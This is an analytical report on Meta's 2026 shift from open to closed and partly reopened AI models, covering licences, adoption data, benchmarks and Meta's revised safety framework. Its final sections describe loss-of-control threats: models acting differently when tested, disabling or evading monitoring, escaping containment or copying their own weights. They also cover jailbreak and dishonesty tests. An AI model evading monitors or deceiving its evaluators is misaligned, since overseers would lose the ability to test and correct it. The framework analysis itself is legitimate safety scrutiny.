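Outsiders at first had less access to Muse Spark than to the closed models Meta had long criticised. Meta offered it through the Meta AI app and website, with a private API preview for selected users (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic sold API access to any business, so Fortune judged Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid models. Meta made the API generally available to developers in July, with version 1.1.

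Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open language model in more than a year. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, small enough for a home computer, partly by storing each weight in only four bits. It reported little or no loss of quality on the tasks the model was built for.

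Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material it covers, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices. It has no user limit and no list of forbidden purposes. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed it in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". The licence alone does not make Glimmer open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires detailed information about training data. Much of Glimmer's training data came from a closed model.

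Muse Spark Open is a much larger model with a stricter licence. Like Maverick, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits on two of these machines but not on one.

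Meta wrote that its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, was less pleased with them:

- a company that uses the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta;
- products built on the model must display "Built with Muse";
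- users must accept a list of forbidden purposes;
- the terms also cover the model's output and altered copies of the model, so it is unclear whether people can safely use its output to train other models.

Companies may still use the model for their own research and internal applications. The revenue limit is the largest change from Llama. Llama's limit was 700 million monthly users, which only a handful of companies had, but the new limit is $240 million in annual revenue, which many little-known firms reach. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He still thinks a complicated licence is an unnecessary risk while Meta is trying to win developers back.

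### Does Meta open models a step behind its best?

Muse Spark Open appeared three days after Muse Wonder, which Meta described as its most capable series. Lambert thinks the open model is very probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, because Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to publish 1.2, and the open model scores only one point lower than 1.2 on a combined benchmark. If so, Meta was already selling two better generations, 1.3 and Wonder, when it published the model. Glimmer, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, was also well behind Meta's best. Both releases suggest that Meta sells its best model and gives away a model a step or two below it.

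This would be a change from the Llama years. Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's best model when the company published its weights, and Maverick was the best model Meta had finished when it published those weights.

However, Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 while that was still its best available model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Zuckerberg expected to publish them within weeks. Publication took 66 days, and by then Meta had released two newer generations.

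The gap may therefore have come from the time an open release takes, rather than from a plan to keep the open models behind. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and Muse Wonder 95 days later, with 1.2 and 1.3 in between, or about one new generation every 32 days. If Meta needs two months to prepare a model for open release and launches a better one every month, its open models will always be about two generations old. The same would be true if Meta were deliberately holding the weights back until it had something better to sell, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

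Muse Ember fits the pattern less well because it is far from Meta's best model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) offers it only through the API and does not mention publishing the weights. Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above a Mistral model that had scored 38 in October. Unless the index changed in between, Meta is charging for a less capable model than one it had already released openly.

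The record supports a limit on what Meta opens: since Llama 4, it has not published the weights of its best current model. Publishing the weights of even one model while it was still Meta's best would show that this limit no longer holds. The record does not show that Meta opens all its weaker models. Ember is already evidence against that, and Muse Spark 1.3 is a further test. It has been behind Wonder since October, so Meta should publish its weights soon if it routinely opens older models. Two open releases are very few from which to infer a policy, and Zuckerberg has described the policy only loosely, telling the same podcast in September that "It's not that everything we do is open source either".

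### Explanations for closing and reopening

Meta closed its models in April 2026 and partly reopened them in August. The income from selling access best explains the closing. Competition from Chinese open models best explains when Meta reopened and what kind of model it released. Safety had some influence on how Meta published the weights, but it does not explain well which models stayed closed.

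#### Cost and trade secrets

Meta spent far more on AI after 2025 than before, but that alone does not explain why it kept models closed, since it pays to train a model whether or not it publishes the weights. A high training cost is a reason to withhold the weights only if Meta hopes to recover the money through sales, or if the money bought knowledge that rivals could copy.

Some evidence suggests that Meta was concerned about copying. Shortly before Muse Spark's launch, MediaPost reported that Meta would begin with closed models partly to "protect specifications". Published weights reveal a model's architecture, though not its data or training methods. Meta also had more to protect than before. It said it had spent nine months rebuilding the first stage of training and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If secrecy was the reason, it did not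 last long. Six months after Muse Spark's launch, Muse Spark Open gave competitors the architecture of a later model in the same series.

#### Income from an API

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that openness might stop helping Meta if the model itself became the product. The model became the product in July 2026, when Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 for $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) reports that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Before that, it had only received a share of what other companies earned from hosting Llama. Meta has since added subscriptions to Muse Code.

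A company that sells a model has a reason to keep its weights private, as Modelco did in the earlier example. Ember is the clearest case. Meta advertises it mainly as good value for complex reasoning and for the tasks that agents repeat all day, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If Meta published the weights, hosting companies could sell the same model and compete with Meta on price, which is Ember's main attraction.

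This explanation also fits the licence for Muse Spark Open. Its revenue limit lets small developers use Muse for free but makes large hosts negotiate with Meta, so Meta can publish the model and still earn money from it. Lambert writes that other developers of open models use such limits to get a share of hosts' revenue.

The early dates fit less well, since Meta kept Muse Spark closed for three months before it offered a public API. But it was already testing an API with selected partners, and publishing the weights in April would have undercut the business it was about to start. Meta's prices are also low, at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models, according to Zuckerberg. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he aimed to offer strong models "at very low cost". The low prices suggest that Meta wanted customers more than immediate profit, but it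 would have had fewer customers if anyone could have offered the same model.

Meta's other plans for making money do not depend on closed weights. The Next Web reports that Muse, the personal agent, has a large free allowance, that businesses can connect it to Meta's advertising systems, and that Zuckerberg wants Meta to eventually take a small share of the purchases Muse makes. If this income becomes much larger than API revenue, Meta will be closer to Adco's position again and have less reason to keep its models closed.

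#### Safety

Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason in July 2025, and the concern had a real basis. Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons partly to guardrails in the system around the model, which do not come with downloaded weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own closed assistant. Meta would have needed a separate assessment to publish the weights.

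Meta's later behaviour also gives some support. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says Meta delayed the model's most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra training to resist misuse when people run it without outside filters, which may account for part of the 66 days.

Meta's choice of which models to close does not fit a safety explanation. If Meta closed models because they were dangerous, it should have kept the more capable ones closed and published the less capable ones. Instead, it published Muse Spark Open and kept the less capable Ember closed. A model can be dangerous despite a lower score on a general index, so Meta could have found a specific hazard in Ember, but its announcement does not mention one.

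Zuckerberg's stated view of the danger had also shifted by August 2026. He told Axios that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. In the September interview he called it "quite dangerous" for other companies to train advanced models and not release them. He was objecting to models that nobody outside a company can use, so he could offer Muse Wonder through an API and withhold its weights without contradicting himself. But the objection makes it harder to believe that fear of misuse was his main reason for closing models a few months earlier.

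#### Chinese open models

While Meta's models were closed, Chinese companies took over the market for open ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Lambert estimates that, without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Zuckerberg made this competition a theme of *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published on the day Glimmer came out. Nolan quotes him as writing that the goal should be for American open models "to be the best globally".

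Because of this competition, Meta lost few sales by publishing Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranked it somewhat below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which people could already download, so customers did not need to pay Meta for a model of that quality. Muse Wonder was well ahead of the open models, and Meta could still charge for its higher quality. Lambert has also found that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so Meta could hope for many users even with a model that was not the best.

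The Chinese models cannot explain why Meta first kept its own models closed. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, before Llama 4, and Meta responded by publishing more models. By the summer of 2026 there were many strong Chinese models, and Meta had a better product to sell.

#### Developers' complaints

The closed release in April disappointed many developers. The software engineer Addy Osmani collected reactions from people who had built on Llama, including one who called the decision a major fumble that Meta could still fix. Osmani hoped Meta would reconsider, but accepted that it had competitive, safety and regulatory reasons for caution.

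There is little sign that the complaints changed Meta's mind, because it had announced a partial return to openness before hearing them. On the day Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). MediaPost had reported the same plan earlier. The August move was therefore less of a reversal than the headlines suggested. Developers may have influenced the details, since Glimmer has the kind of licence they had wanted for years, but two months later Meta went back to its own restrictive terms for the larger model.

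#### US policy

Meta published Glimmer while it was campaigning to influence the American government. Zuckerberg's essay in August asked it to remove obstacles to American open models, and he had made similar arguments in The Wall Street Journal in July. Such a request is more persuasive from a company that has just released an open model. Nolan thought that openness would give Meta "a political argument for user and government support".

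OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against Chinese open models and large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). The Trump administration had promised to act against Chinese companies that distilled American models. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). This position suits a developer that is behind, because it can learn more from the leaders' output than they can learn from its own. He also complained that American companies were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data, an issue over which authors had sued Meta.

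The campaign probably affected the timing of the August announcement. It is a less convincing explanation for the decision to reopen, which Meta had announced four months earlier. There is no evidence that the government offered Meta anything in return.

European law offered Meta even less, because the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier releases (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

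## Did open release help Meta catch up?

Open release made Llama the most popular family of open models for about a year, but there is little evidence that it made Meta's models better or earned Meta much money. Meta's open models came close to the leading models in July 2024 but were far behind in April 2025. Meta came close again in 2026 with closed models.

Releasing Llama openly might have brought Meta adoption, better models or financial gain, and the evidence for each would be different. Adoption would show in how often people downloaded Llama and built on it. If openness improved the models, Meta should have gained on its closed rivals, and later versions should include identifiable outside work. Financial gain would show in payments from customers and hosting companies, or in lower costs.

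### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. It counted downloads and derivatives, which are models other people make by fine-tuning or adapting an existing one. Llama's main competitor was Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
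| Share of new derivatives, winter 2023–24 | 25% (November) | 1% (January) |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |
| Total downloads by September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |

Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after Llama 3.1 came out. The date Qwen overtook it is less clear. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead to June 2024 in one passage, but they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam and put Llama ahead in the second half of the year. From May 2025, Qwen's share was regularly 40% or more.

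The gap has since widened. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama had, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Hugging Face also counted 227 million downloads of Meta's models so far that year and 418 million of Google's (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

Llama lost paying users even faster. OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models. In January 2025 Llama handled 37.4% of the text that OpenRouter's customers processed with open models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had taken up to three quarters of the total by June, and by August no Llama model was among the ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures.

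Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model. Llama's history fits this pattern, since developers adopted it when it was the best free model and switched once better ones were available, as Patel had suggested to Zuckerberg they could.

Some users stayed with Llama. In May 2026, almost two years after its release, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads. Neither Llama 4 Scout nor Llama 4 Maverick made the top ten for its size.

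#### Why downloads are a weak measure

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A programmer whose automated tests each fetch a small model may add hundreds, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Small models therefore dominate the totals. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many as one with 400 billion. Part of Qwen's lead comes from its many small models. In February 2026, six of them had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese companies combined.

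The totals also vary widely by source. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, more than Lambert and Brand counted for the whole Llama family in over two years. Lambert and Brand had filtered suspicious spikes out of the older data. Praas and colleagues used the public dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). According to that paper, the dashboard's figures are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, from which the company removes duplicates.

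Alibaba's claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads is also unclear. Rai describes it as a six-month total, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade promotion body, calls it a cumulative total across all platforms.

Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, since each one took some work to make. Lambert and Brand found that the different measures showed the same trends, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Llama led and then lost its lead, but not to say by exactly how much.

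### Meta against its rivals at four dates

The first three rows of the table use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Eight points on this scale is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last row uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which has a different scale, so its numbers can't be compared with those in the other rows.

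| Date | Meta's best model | Leading closed rival | Strong open rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B: 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130 | Mistral Large 2: 128 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick: 133 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 145 | DeepSeek-R1: 140 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark: 155 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158 | Kimi K2.5: 148 |
| September 2026 (other index) | Muse Spark 1.3: 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | GLM-5.3: 60 |

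In July 2024, Meta's model was the highest-scoring open model and about level with the best closed one. The one-point gap between it and Claude was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Nine months later Meta was 12 points behind Google and 7 behind DeepSeek. This comparison is slightly unfair to Maverick, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Maverick is not. Maverick matched the original DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model either. But DeepSeek had released that version in December 2024, and its March update was already 4 points better.

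Muse Spark brought Meta back to within 3 points of the best closed model in April 2026. It was also 7 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 and 5 ahead of GLM-5.1, a newer model that Epoch AI's table does not label as open or closed. In *Muse Spark* (2026), Artificial Analysis also placed it behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a score of 52, compared with 18 for Maverick at its release. Its weakness was coding, where it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, ten points below GPT-5.4, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama*.

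Meta's lead over open models did not last long. For much of the summer, anyone could download a model that scored higher than the best one Meta was selling. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 scored 57 in mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 51 the week before. Version 1.2 reached only 54 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

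Meta overtook the open models again in September with Muse Spark 1.3. A preview for Meta's partners scored 62, and the version on general sale scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Constantin reports that Wang called the model competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. On this index, it did lead the Chinese models by a point or two, but the comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 was generous.

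Muse Wonder may have narrowed the gap further. Its larger version has a rating of 1857 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which compares models on professional tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856. These differences are well within the margins of error. But this is a single test, and Muse Spark 1.3 did better on this kind of work than on some others.

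Comparing scores from different months can mislead, because Artificial Analysis revises its index to keep it difficult. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April and 43 on the version in use in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at launch, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now lists its score as 37. The small Muse Ember scored 36 in November. If these last two scores come from the same version of the index, Ember may be more capable than Muse Spark Open, which Meta made from the older Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open and keep Ember closed would then be easier to reconcile with caution about safety.

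#### Muse Spark Open and the Chinese models

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Meta's own results support this. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines.

In the same results, Muse Spark Open trailed the Chinese models at coding. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3 (85), GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8. It scored 89.2, the highest of any model Meta listed, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools a task needs.

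Meta chose the tests and the competitors, so its wins deserve some caution. The coding result is more believable because it is unfavourable to Meta. By the autumn of 2026, then, Meta's closed models were near the frontier, but its open models were behind those of several Chinese companies.

### What other developers took from Llama

Open release most directly helped organisations that could not afford to train a large model from scratch. Epoch AI's list includes Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington made from Llama 3.1, and Hermes 2 Theta, which the start-ups Nous Research and Arcee AI made from Llama 3. Meta had paid for the expensive first stage of training, and these groups carried out the second stage themselves.

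DeepSeek also used Llama, although it could train large models itself. In January 2025 it took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on text written by its R1 model. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had some of R1's reasoning skill but about a tenth of its parameters, so people could run it on much cheaper hardware. It had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. A similar model that DeepSeek made from Qwen had 24.7 million. Llama was useful to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek could have used Qwen alone.

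Developers could also copy Meta's methods without using its weights. In its January 2024 paper on its first large language model, DeepSeek said that the detailed design largely followed LLaMA's. But LLaMA itself combined techniques that other laboratories had published, and DeepSeek soon moved to a different design, so this doesn't mean that DeepSeek owed its later success to Meta. Meta contributed a tested combination of techniques, which saved others some experiments.

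Meta could borrow from its competitors in return. Mistral and DeepSeek had both published mixture-of-experts models before Meta adopted that design for Llama 4, and Meta was free to study R1 and the version of Llama that DeepSeek had improved. But Meta could have done all this without publishing anything itself, so its own openness helped only if it led to improvements that would not otherwise have existed.

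No published evidence shows that Llama's many derivatives brought Meta improvements of that kind. After the peak in derivatives, Meta next released Llama 3.2 and 3.3, which were smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and scored lower on Epoch AI's index, and then Llama 4. If thousands of outside projects were making Meta much better at training models, Llama 4 should have done better against DeepSeek. The projects may still have helped Meta in ways that benchmarks don't measure, such as by finding faults.

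Openness probably helped other trailing developers more than it helped Meta. A strong model that was expensive to train was the most useful thing Meta gave away, and the developers with the least money gained most from it. Open developers as a group still trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind since January 2026, though its other estimate is three months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the delay at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

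### Income and savings

Meta has not published how much it earned from Llama. It received a share of hosting companies' revenue, but too little is public to estimate the amount. If OpenRouter's customers were at all typical, this income must have fallen sharply in 2025 as they moved to other models.

Meta began direct sales only in July 2026, with a closed model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the API at launch as a preview for American customers, with a waiting list, so it probably earned little at first. The model's main attraction is its low price. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, less than any other model that scored 59 or more, including the open GLM-5.3 at $0.68. Llama may have made developers more willing to try Meta's API, but a cheap and capable model would attract them anyway.

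Publishing Muse Spark Open might bring in some money from large hosts, though accounts of the licence's revenue limit differ. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, but Riley puts it at $20 million over twelve months and says it applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service.

The savings Zuckerberg hoped for are more plausible than the income, though just as hard to measure. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it listed seven existing programs that could run the model, most written by outsiders, with versions tuned for chips from four manufacturers. One of them, llama.cpp, began as a way to run the first Llama on ordinary computers. Outsiders built the kind of ecosystem Zuckerberg had described, and Llama helped to start it. But the same programs run Qwen and DeepSeek models, so Meta's competitors save money too. Meta could also use free software of this kind for its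 closed models, and would still have access to it if it stopped publishing model weights.

### The recovery with closed models

Meta published its models, fell behind, closed them and then caught up, which seems to count against openness. But Meta also made other big changes between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. It bought its stake in Scale AI, hired expensive researchers and rebuilt its training methods. It later trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

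Keeping the weights closed can't have done much to produce Muse Spark. Meta decides whether to publish a model's weights after training it, and publishing them would not have lowered Muse Spark's scores in April 2026. Closing the models could have helped indirectly by bringing in money for research, but Meta didn't start selling API access until three months later. Secrecy makes it harder for competitors to copy Meta, but that only helps Meta keep a lead it already has. Zuckerberg may have been more willing to spend so much because he expected to sell a closed model, though Meta had also spent heavily on Llama.

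Llama 4's failure is equally weak evidence that openness held Meta back. Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations and training Scout took 4.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ for R1, which was also open and scored much higher. This comparison rules out open weights and a lack of computing power as Meta's problem. Zuckerberg's explanation, that Meta had taken the wrong approach to training, fits better.

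Meta's success in 2024 is also weak evidence that openness helped. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 2 was 9 to 13 points behind GPT-4, depending on the GPT-4 version. Llama 3 was 5 points behind the best closed model in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 was 1 point behind in July. Meta published the weights of all three models, but it also used far more computing power for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2, which could explain most of the progress without any help from outsiders.

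Other companies' records also suggest that a trailing developer can catch up with either open or closed models. Elon Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025 with Grok 4, a closed model that took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A year later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Money, computing power and skilled researchers appear to matter far more than whether a developer releases its models' weights.

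A better test would need information that only Meta has, such as which outside improvements its engineers adopted and how many researchers joined because of its openness. Without that information, nobody can say how Llama would have developed as a closed model. It might have done slightly worse without outside help, or Meta might have started selling access earlier and used the money to train better models.

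Whether openness failed also depends on what Meta wanted from it. Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 was wrong. But he also wanted to prevent a few closed companies from controlling access to AI, and by 2026 developers could choose among many strong free models. Most of these came from China, and DeepSeek or Alibaba might well have published theirs without Meta's example, but the models still give Meta some protection against closed companies limiting its access.

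## How did Meta's safety rules and practice change in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a longer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta dropped the instruction to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it extended the rules to more models and dangers, published some of its pass marks and promised a safety report with every frontier release. The new rules are stricter overall for a developer that is behind its competitors, because Meta can no longer discount a danger so easily by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. The rules still leave most decisions to the executive who runs model development, and Meta published less than it had promised when it next released the weights of a large model.

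### From stopping to mitigating

Meta calls the new framework version 2 and lists the main changes in a log at the end. The table compares version 2 with version 1.1 and includes some changes that are not in the log.

| Subject | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Mostly a new label |
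| Test for critical risk | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Further development could "substantially contribute" to one, or deployment could uniquely enable one | Tighter |
| Access to dangerous models inside Meta | A few experts, or a core research team | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Models covered | Those at or beyond the frontier | Also those that go beyond Meta's own earlier models | Tighter |
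| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | Clearer, but not independent |
| Safety results | A general plan to share information | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

The new labels change Meta's rules less than their wording suggests. Under version 1.1, Meta could already resume work on a critical model after finding adequate safeguards, and could release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta has dropped the pause while staff investigated. In one passage of the new framework, Meta allows further development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but in the table of thresholds it requires only that the risks be "within acceptable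 levels", which it does not define.

Meta concedes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need access to the weights. Work on such a model might therefore stop in practice. But a company that is behind would be under pressure to find a way to continue, and it could argue with a condition about acceptable levels more easily than with a plain order to stop.

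Another change works in the opposite direction. Meta removed the procedure that let staff lower a critical model's rating after adding another obstacle to the framework. It may still consider how hard it would be for an attacker to get restricted materials or laboratory space, but it does so during the assessment instead of rewriting the test afterwards.

The change log describes "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. That is slightly wrong, since version 1.1 used "significant uplift" for high risk, and version 2 keeps "uniquely enable" as one of two routes to a critical rating. The new phrase means the model is "a material factor" in an outcome, which is a much lower bar than uniqueness but no more precise than "significant uplift". Senior staff still decide what counts as material.

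Meta promised in version 2 that the log would include a justification for each change, but the log describes the changes without giving reasons. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement accompanying the framework, called the new version "more rigorous" and did not mention that Meta had removed the order to stop.

### A baseline without other companies' models

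Version 1.1 measured a new model against everything already available, including rivals' models, so each release could make the next one look harmless. Version 2 partly fixes this by counting an outcome as "net new" if nobody can bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Two of the three cyberattack outcomes and the one on scams use a similar comparison for cost and time. The new baseline matters more for a developer that trails its rivals than most of the changes in Meta's change log, which does not mention it.

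Suppose a rival already offers a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in popular software, and Meta has just trained one that is equally good at it.

| Question | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Meta drop this danger from its list because the rival's model exists? | Yes | No |
| Could Meta's model be rated critical? | No, because it is not unique | Yes, if further development could substantially contribute to an attack |
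| Could it be rated high? | No, because that level excluded models that enable a scenario | Yes, if it would be a material factor in an attack |

As under its old approach, Meta still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models. If the group used a rival's model, the study would find no uplift, and staff could cite that as evidence that Meta's model was not a material factor. To make its rules consistent, Meta would need to change its definition of the control group.

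Meta also rewrote the definition of frontier AI, which had arguably exempted every model that was not the best in the world. A model now counts if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models;
- it is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards;
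- Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning.

The first condition matters most while Meta is behind, because it covers a model that improves on Meta's last one even if several competitors are ahead. Meta applied the rules to Muse Spark under this condition. The second condition keeps later models under the rules once one model has proved dangerous. The third would not have covered even the largest Llama 3.1 model. A small model such as Muse Glimmer, which is weaker than the model it imitates, could fall outside all three.

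### Loss of control

Version 1.1 of Meta's safety framework dealt only with people misusing a model. In version 2, Meta added loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world.

Because this could end badly in too many ways to list, Meta chose to watch two controls that it relies on today. The first is its ability to judge a model's safety before deployment. Meta could lose this ability if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if a model behaves well in tests but differently in use. The second is its ability to monitor a model in operation, which a model could undermine by disabling the monitoring software or learning to act without triggering it.

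This approach lets staff test for these failures now, without having to predict a particular disaster. However, Meta lists a model escaping its containment, or copying its own weights to another computer, only among "emerging" threats that need more research, so these failures do not yet affect a model's rating. The same list includes AI that controls machines such as swarms of drones. It also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, because Meta considers materials a greater obstacle than knowledge.

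### Who decides

Version 1.1 left the final decision to "a leadership team". Version 2 gives it to Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, who assign each model's risk level and can approve its deployment. This makes it clear who is responsible. But the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the division that builds the models, and he supervises the director. If a model is late and a competitor has just released a better one, Wang has to explain the delay while also deciding whether the model needs more safety tests.

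Meta has some checks on the two executives. A separate internal group periodically reviews risk management, the board oversees compliance, and staff can report violations anonymously. But these reports also go to the chief AI officer and the director.

Zuckerberg promised a stronger check in his August essay, writing that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors, who do not build models for a living, would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. But Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and he holds most of the votes that elect those directors. They would also depend on Wang's staff for the test results unless they hired their own experts.

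### The pass marks

Version 1.1 of Meta's safety framework had no numbers for deciding how dangerous a model was. Version 2 has several, which Meta often presents as examples that it may revise. Some trigger further tests and others are conditions for release.

| Test | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking challenges | 75% within ten attempts | A model that reaches this in any category must take harder tests, and Meta treats it as high risk until it has |
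| BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons | At least 80% safe answers | Condition for release |
| BioTIER with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals | At least 40% safe answers | Condition for release |
| Software engineering tasks | Two hours of a professional's time | A model that completes such tasks consistently and alone must take harder loss-of-control tests |
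| MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure | At least 40% honest | Condition for models with certain abilities |
| Agent Misalignment, which tests whether a model acting on its own does harmful things | At most 50% harmful | Condition for models with certain abilities |

The hacking threshold is quite sensitive because it allows ten attempts at each challenge (pass@10). A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. A model that usually fails can therefore trigger the harder tests, which is sensible because a real attacker can also keep trying. To be rated high, the model must then do something closer to a real attack, such as breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

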